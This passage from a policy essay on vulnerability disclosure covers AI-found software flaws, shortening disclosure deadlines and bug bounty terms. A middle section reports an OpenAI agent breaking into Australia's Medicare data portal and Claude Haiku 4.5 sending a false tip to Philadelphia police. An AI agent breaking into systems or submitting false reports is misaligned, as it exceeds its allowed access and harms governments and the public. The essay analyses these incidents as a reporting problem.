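Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. That share will rise, because many reports were recent, and some that Anthropic sent without an outside check may be mistaken. The counts also leave out flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Still, people cannot check and fix flaws nearly as fast as the models find them. While Anthropic's staff were checking and submitting their first Firefox flaw to Mozilla, the browser's maker, Claude found 50 more ways to crash the program. Anthropic says Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk.

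Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 90 days for flaws it reports in 2026. For those it reports from 1 January 2027, the target is 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest, with possible extensions. A simple model shows why a finder might do this. If other people find a given flaw after T days on average, and their chance of finding it is the same every day, the chance that somebody else finds it within a deadline of D days is

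P = 1 − e^(−D/T)

If T is two years, a 90-day deadline carries a risk of about 12 per cent. If AI reduces T to 90 days, the risk rises to 63 per cent, and shortening the deadline to 30 days lowers it to 28 per cent. These values of T are invented. A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, and many of them are volunteers. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with any project before sending it a large number of reports, and will include a suggested patch where it can.

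A deadline also has to be believable. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, complained within weeks of the dashboard's launch that Anthropic had let ten findings pass its 90-day limit without publishing them. Waiting may have been better for those projects' users, but vendors will take a deadline less seriously if the finder often ignores it.

Outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems have less power over the company than it has over others. In a version of its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to tell nobody until it has confirmed in writing that they may. Those terms set no date after which a finder can publish without permission. Such a deadline was the main thing CERT/CC's critics won in 2000. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in which the company promises to evaluate reports promptly, also excludes anyone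 living in a country under US sanctions.

### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police site

AI companies have been slower to report harm their own agents have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

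In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Part of that delay occurred because nobody had noticed what the model had done, which no reporting rule would have prevented.

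Coordinated disclosure allows people to delay telling the public, but not the organisation that has to deal with the problem. The Australian government needed to know quickly so that it could secure the portal and check whether anyone's records had been exposed. OpenAI could have told the government privately and still waited to publish.

These cases also lacked the usual pressure from an independent finder waiting to publish, because the AI company had made the agent and held the records of its actions. Legal deadlines can replace some of that pressure, though California's 15-day rule requires a report to the state, not to the victim. Even so, by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, that outsiders might otherwise never have heard about.

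### The five conditions in computer security

| Condition | Ordinary software | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | None, since anyone can find and report a flaw | None, and ordinary users also find flaws |
| Shared norms | Strong on private reporting, less so on the length of the deadline | Borrowed from software, with disputes over what counts as a flaw |
| Point of control | The vendor for the patch, and the finder for publication | The developer for hosted models, but nobody for downloaded weights |
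| Say over use | Some until publication, little afterwards | Some while a company keeps a model or finding private |
| Body that can decide and punish | None for the whole field, though CERT/CC coordinates and some laws now apply | None for the whole field, though some laws require incident reports |

Security researchers managed without a clear membership or a governing body because one researcher who found a flaw could enforce the disclosure custom by publishing, and a patch could end most disputes. AI companies weaken that researcher's position when they require permission to publish, and they may be unable to patch a model once people have downloaded it.

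Researchers also gave up much less under this custom than under the moratorium of 1974. They had to keep a flaw to themselves for a few weeks or months, and then they could publish it and take the credit. In the meantime, they could look for more flaws.
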